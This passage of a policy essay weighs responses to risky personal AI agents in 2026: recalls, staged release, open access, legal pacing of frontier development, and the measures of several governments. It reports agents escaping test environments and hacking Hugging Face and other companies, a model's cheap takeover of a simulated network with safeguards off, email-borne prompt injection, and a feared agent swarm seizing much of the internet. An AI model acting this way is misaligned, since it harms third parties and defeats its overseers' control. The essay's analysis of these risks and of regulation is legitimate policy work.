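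The proposal does not cover chatbots, so it is narrower than it first sounds. Marcus argues in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that a model's raw power matters less than whether anyone can control it and whether it is free to roam the internet. Marcus also recalled in UnHerd that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops, made things up and cost a lot to run, so people soon lost patience with it. Its unreliability kept it from doing much damage. That accidental protection is mostly gone, because Muse and Dots work well enough for people to keep using them.

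Some security specialists share the worry about consumer products. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* quotes Hed Kovetz, who would love an agent to handle his paperwork but doesn't trust Muse or Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He thinks the companies rushed these products to market without enough security.

The comparison with car recalls fails because prompt injection has no complete fix. A carmaker can replace a faulty brake and return the car, but a recall of AI agents "until they can be fixed" could last indefinitely. A recall would also miss some of the riskiest software. Meta and OpenAI can switch off their agents centrally, but nobody can recall the copies of OpenClaw on people's own computers. If Muse were recalled, some of its users might move to OpenClaw, which leaves its sandbox off by default.

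These objections are much weaker against a partial recall. For example, a company could switch off open web browsing for agents that can read private mail and leave everything else running. Marcus has also proposed measures that don't depend on a perfect repair. He wants independent scientists to review AI systems much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, which it can approve even if they have side effects. In a PBS interview, he suggested industry standards that change over time, as in finance. Companies would violate them if they failed to monitor their agents or check that their sandboxes work.

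### Releasing in stages

Altman first released Dots on the expensive Pro plan, partly to learn how people use it. This is a serious answer to the evidence dilemma, because having few users at first limits any damage while the company learns what it couldn't learn before release.

If 100,000 people had each given Dots one task a day during the 64 days before the wider release, it would have received 6.4 million tasks, and a fault that occurs once in a million tasks would have appeared about six times. OpenAI could then have fixed the fault before offering the agent to a much larger group. The company might also learn which controls owners need. According to Ortiz, the December update added a view of background work where owners can stop or redirect a task, which is the kind of improvement a limited release should produce.

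But a company learns nothing from six failures unless the owners notice and report them. The first group was also limited to people willing to pay for a costly plan, who may be more technically experienced than those who join later. OpenAI could afford to expand because it had improved efficiency, but those improvements don't show that expanding was safe. The company didn't publish in advance which results from the first stage would have stopped the second.

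The product also changes between stages. With the expansion, US Plus subscribers got Wallet, a feature for making purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval. Ortiz reports that OpenAI plans to give each Dots agent its own email address so that owners can forward messages to it. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to that address, strangers will be able to send prompt injections directly to the agent. Two months of experience with the September version provides little evidence about that risk.

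Staged release would be more convincing if OpenAI published its conditions for expanding access. Even without published conditions, it is better than a release like OpenClaw's, which let anyone install the software from the first day.

### Making powerful agents available to everyone

Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is that too few people will have powerful AI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on 10 August, four weeks before Meta launched Muse, he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) or everyone will have it. He regards a balance of power as the foundation of safety, and argues that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity has historically ended badly. He also expects invention to come from outsiders, as it did with the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop and believed people could fly.

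On this view, delaying releases also harms people. Rich people already have assistants and lawyers to dispute a bill or find a better insurance policy, and a free AI agent could give everyone else some of the same help. If a government allowed only approved institutions to use the best agents, those institutions would gain an advantage over the people they deal with. Anyone who wants to slow releases therefore has to explain who keeps access in the meantime.

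A balance of power protects much less against accidents, though. If a stranger's email hijacks the traveller's agent, millions of other people having agents does not make her safer. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

Wide access can also help attackers more than defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of a simulated company network, with its safeguards switched off, cost about $50 in computing. A criminal who obtained a model like that could try it on thousands of businesses, many of which have nobody to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Muse doesn't spread power as widely as its user numbers suggest, because every agent runs in Meta's cloud, where Meta can change all of them at once. Zuckerberg's argument fits OpenClaw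 better, since users can run and modify their own copies, but OpenClaw's security record is poor.

### Pacing frontier development by law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the improvement of frontier models. In September, he cited the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its own successors, and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

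Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because there was no good way to use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers couldn't have learned much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models show these behaviours, and researchers can study them. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on that research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

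On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause. He says it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

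Anthropic has adopted a weaker version for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve the abilities of later ones. A waiting period like this costs less progress than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model lets them work g times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays its successor by

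w × (1 − 1/g) days

In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6 on one research task. With g = 1.8, the 14-day wait under Anthropic's rule delays the next model by about six days, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 27 to 40 days. If the next model would otherwise have taken 110 days, the rule adds about 6% to that time and the law would add 24% to 36%. Successive models usually differ by less than Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 do, so the real delays could well be shorter.

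The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day commitment far too small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the commitment, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. He supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude, once self-improvement takes off, to reach the level that worries him, so the 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

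Anthropic's other delay was longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if its safety work isn't ready. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is the best public example of a company using a slowdown for safety work, although we can't tell from the count how many issues were serious. The repairs also do more to protect Anthropic's own systems than its customers' mailboxes.

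OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to VandeHei and Allen, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Thresholds target the danger more directly than a fixed waiting period, but they are much harder to check, because somebody has to measure when a model reaches one and the best models already reach the top of many tests.

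### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Risk assessments and audits have fixed costs. If they came to $5 million, they would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Sacks adds that a large company can spread the cost over one family of models, but businesses are now making many small custom models, and each might need its own assessment.

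Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reported that Sacks had also asked in September why companies that want to slow down need permission from Washington. Anthropic's delay shows that they don't need it. But a company that waits alone may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Competition may explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days when Amodei recommends 60 to 90, or Anthropic may not want to give up much.

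Lawmakers could answer much of the objection about start-ups by applying the rules only to the largest developers. But this would leave a gap in the rules. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

People can distrust Amodei's motives without accepting Sacks's conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that a race between a few companies for customers and investment is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed new rules. He argues that we should stop trusting the industry to regulate itself. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, told Science Media Centre that slowing down "isn't the point" and that governments,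 not AI companies, should lead on clear regulation. A law drafted without the companies would address concerns about who writes the rules better than having no law.

### Expecting slow adoption to leave time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work on exaggerated claims about AI, question whether society needs a special slowdown. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. In sensitive fields such as medicine, safety rules and liability slow adoption further.

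They conclude that society will have time to notice problems and adapt. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, to restrictions on who may have AI. Restrictions, they argue, are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the few companies that comply. In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their view therefore allows for serious accidents, like those caused by cars and industrial chemicals.

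Some evidence about agents supports them. Only about a quarter of the people who set up a Muse agent used it daily. In August 2025, Altman reported that before GPT-5 arrived, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using its reasoning models on a given day, although they had had access to them for months.

The argument is weaker when companies can change behaviour without anyone deciding to adopt anything, as Anthropic did by changing Claude Code's default settings. Homes also lack the institutions that slow adoption in a hospital, and nobody has to approve connecting an agent to a bank account.

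AI agents can also cause harm before most people use them. Thousands of OpenClaw owners had put their control pages on the internet before most people had heard of the program. The Hugging Face attack involved no customers. Slow average adoption probably leaves time to deal with changes in jobs and everyday habits, but it protects much less against a few early users, criminals or laboratories that move quickly.

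### What governments have done

Few government measures apply directly to personal agents. Most concern frontier models or the companies that train them.

| Measure | Date | What it acts on | Effect on personal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force from January 2026 | Large developers of frontier models | Indirect, through the model |
| China's limits on OpenClaw | March 2026 | Use in state bodies | Direct, but only there |
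| EU powers over general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | Models offered in the EU | Mostly indirect |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Companies that signed | Voluntary |
| California's suit against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | The company's past conduct | None so far |

China limited the use of OpenClaw in state bodies, while some local governments supported companies that were building an industry around it. The two policies are compatible if the main concern is government data. An open-source program has no central release for a regulator to stop, but an employer can forbid staff to install it. The limits did little to protect private owners, and support for local versions may have increased their risk. In tests by Wang, Gao and colleagues, four of the five Chinese products carried out more of the dangerous requests than OpenClaw.

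The EU has stronger powers on paper. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) that the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

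On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission may therefore have to argue about how to classify a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation but reached someone else's network.

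These powers apply to Dots mainly through its underlying model. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks from those models. But a harness like OpenClaw isn't a model, and booking flights isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring and credit. An update that lets an agent use saved passwords probably wouldn't trigger the stricter rules by itself.

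Regulation has delayed at least one personal agent. Ortiz attributes the late European launch of Dots to regulatory approvals, without naming them. Pro subscribers in Europe got Dots 64 days after those in the US, while Plus subscribers in both places got it on the same day. The delay also covered the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, so the AI Act can't be the whole explanation. European Pro subscribers avoided two months of exposure to an early version, but nobody has published evidence on whether the approvals made the product safer.

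In the United States, federal action has been voluntary. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. Later that month, the main developers signed a White House accord that Amodei says encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation. As of 2 December, more than eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

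British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for a global pact under which humans must always control AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants such principles to come before a British AI bill. A principle this broad would need much more detail to settle whether an agent must ask its owner before sending an email.

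California has gone further than the federal government with SB 53, a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law doesn't give the state a general power to approve or block releases. It focuses on catastrophic risk, so it does little about a personal agent's everyday mistakes.

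On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit partly avoids the evidence dilemma because a court judges something that has already happened, and the prospect of damages can make other developers more careful beforehand. If the court accepts California's argument, owners of personal agents might later make a similar one when an agent causes foreseeable harm. But cases like this can take years, and OpenAI may have replaced every model and safeguard involved by the time the court rules.
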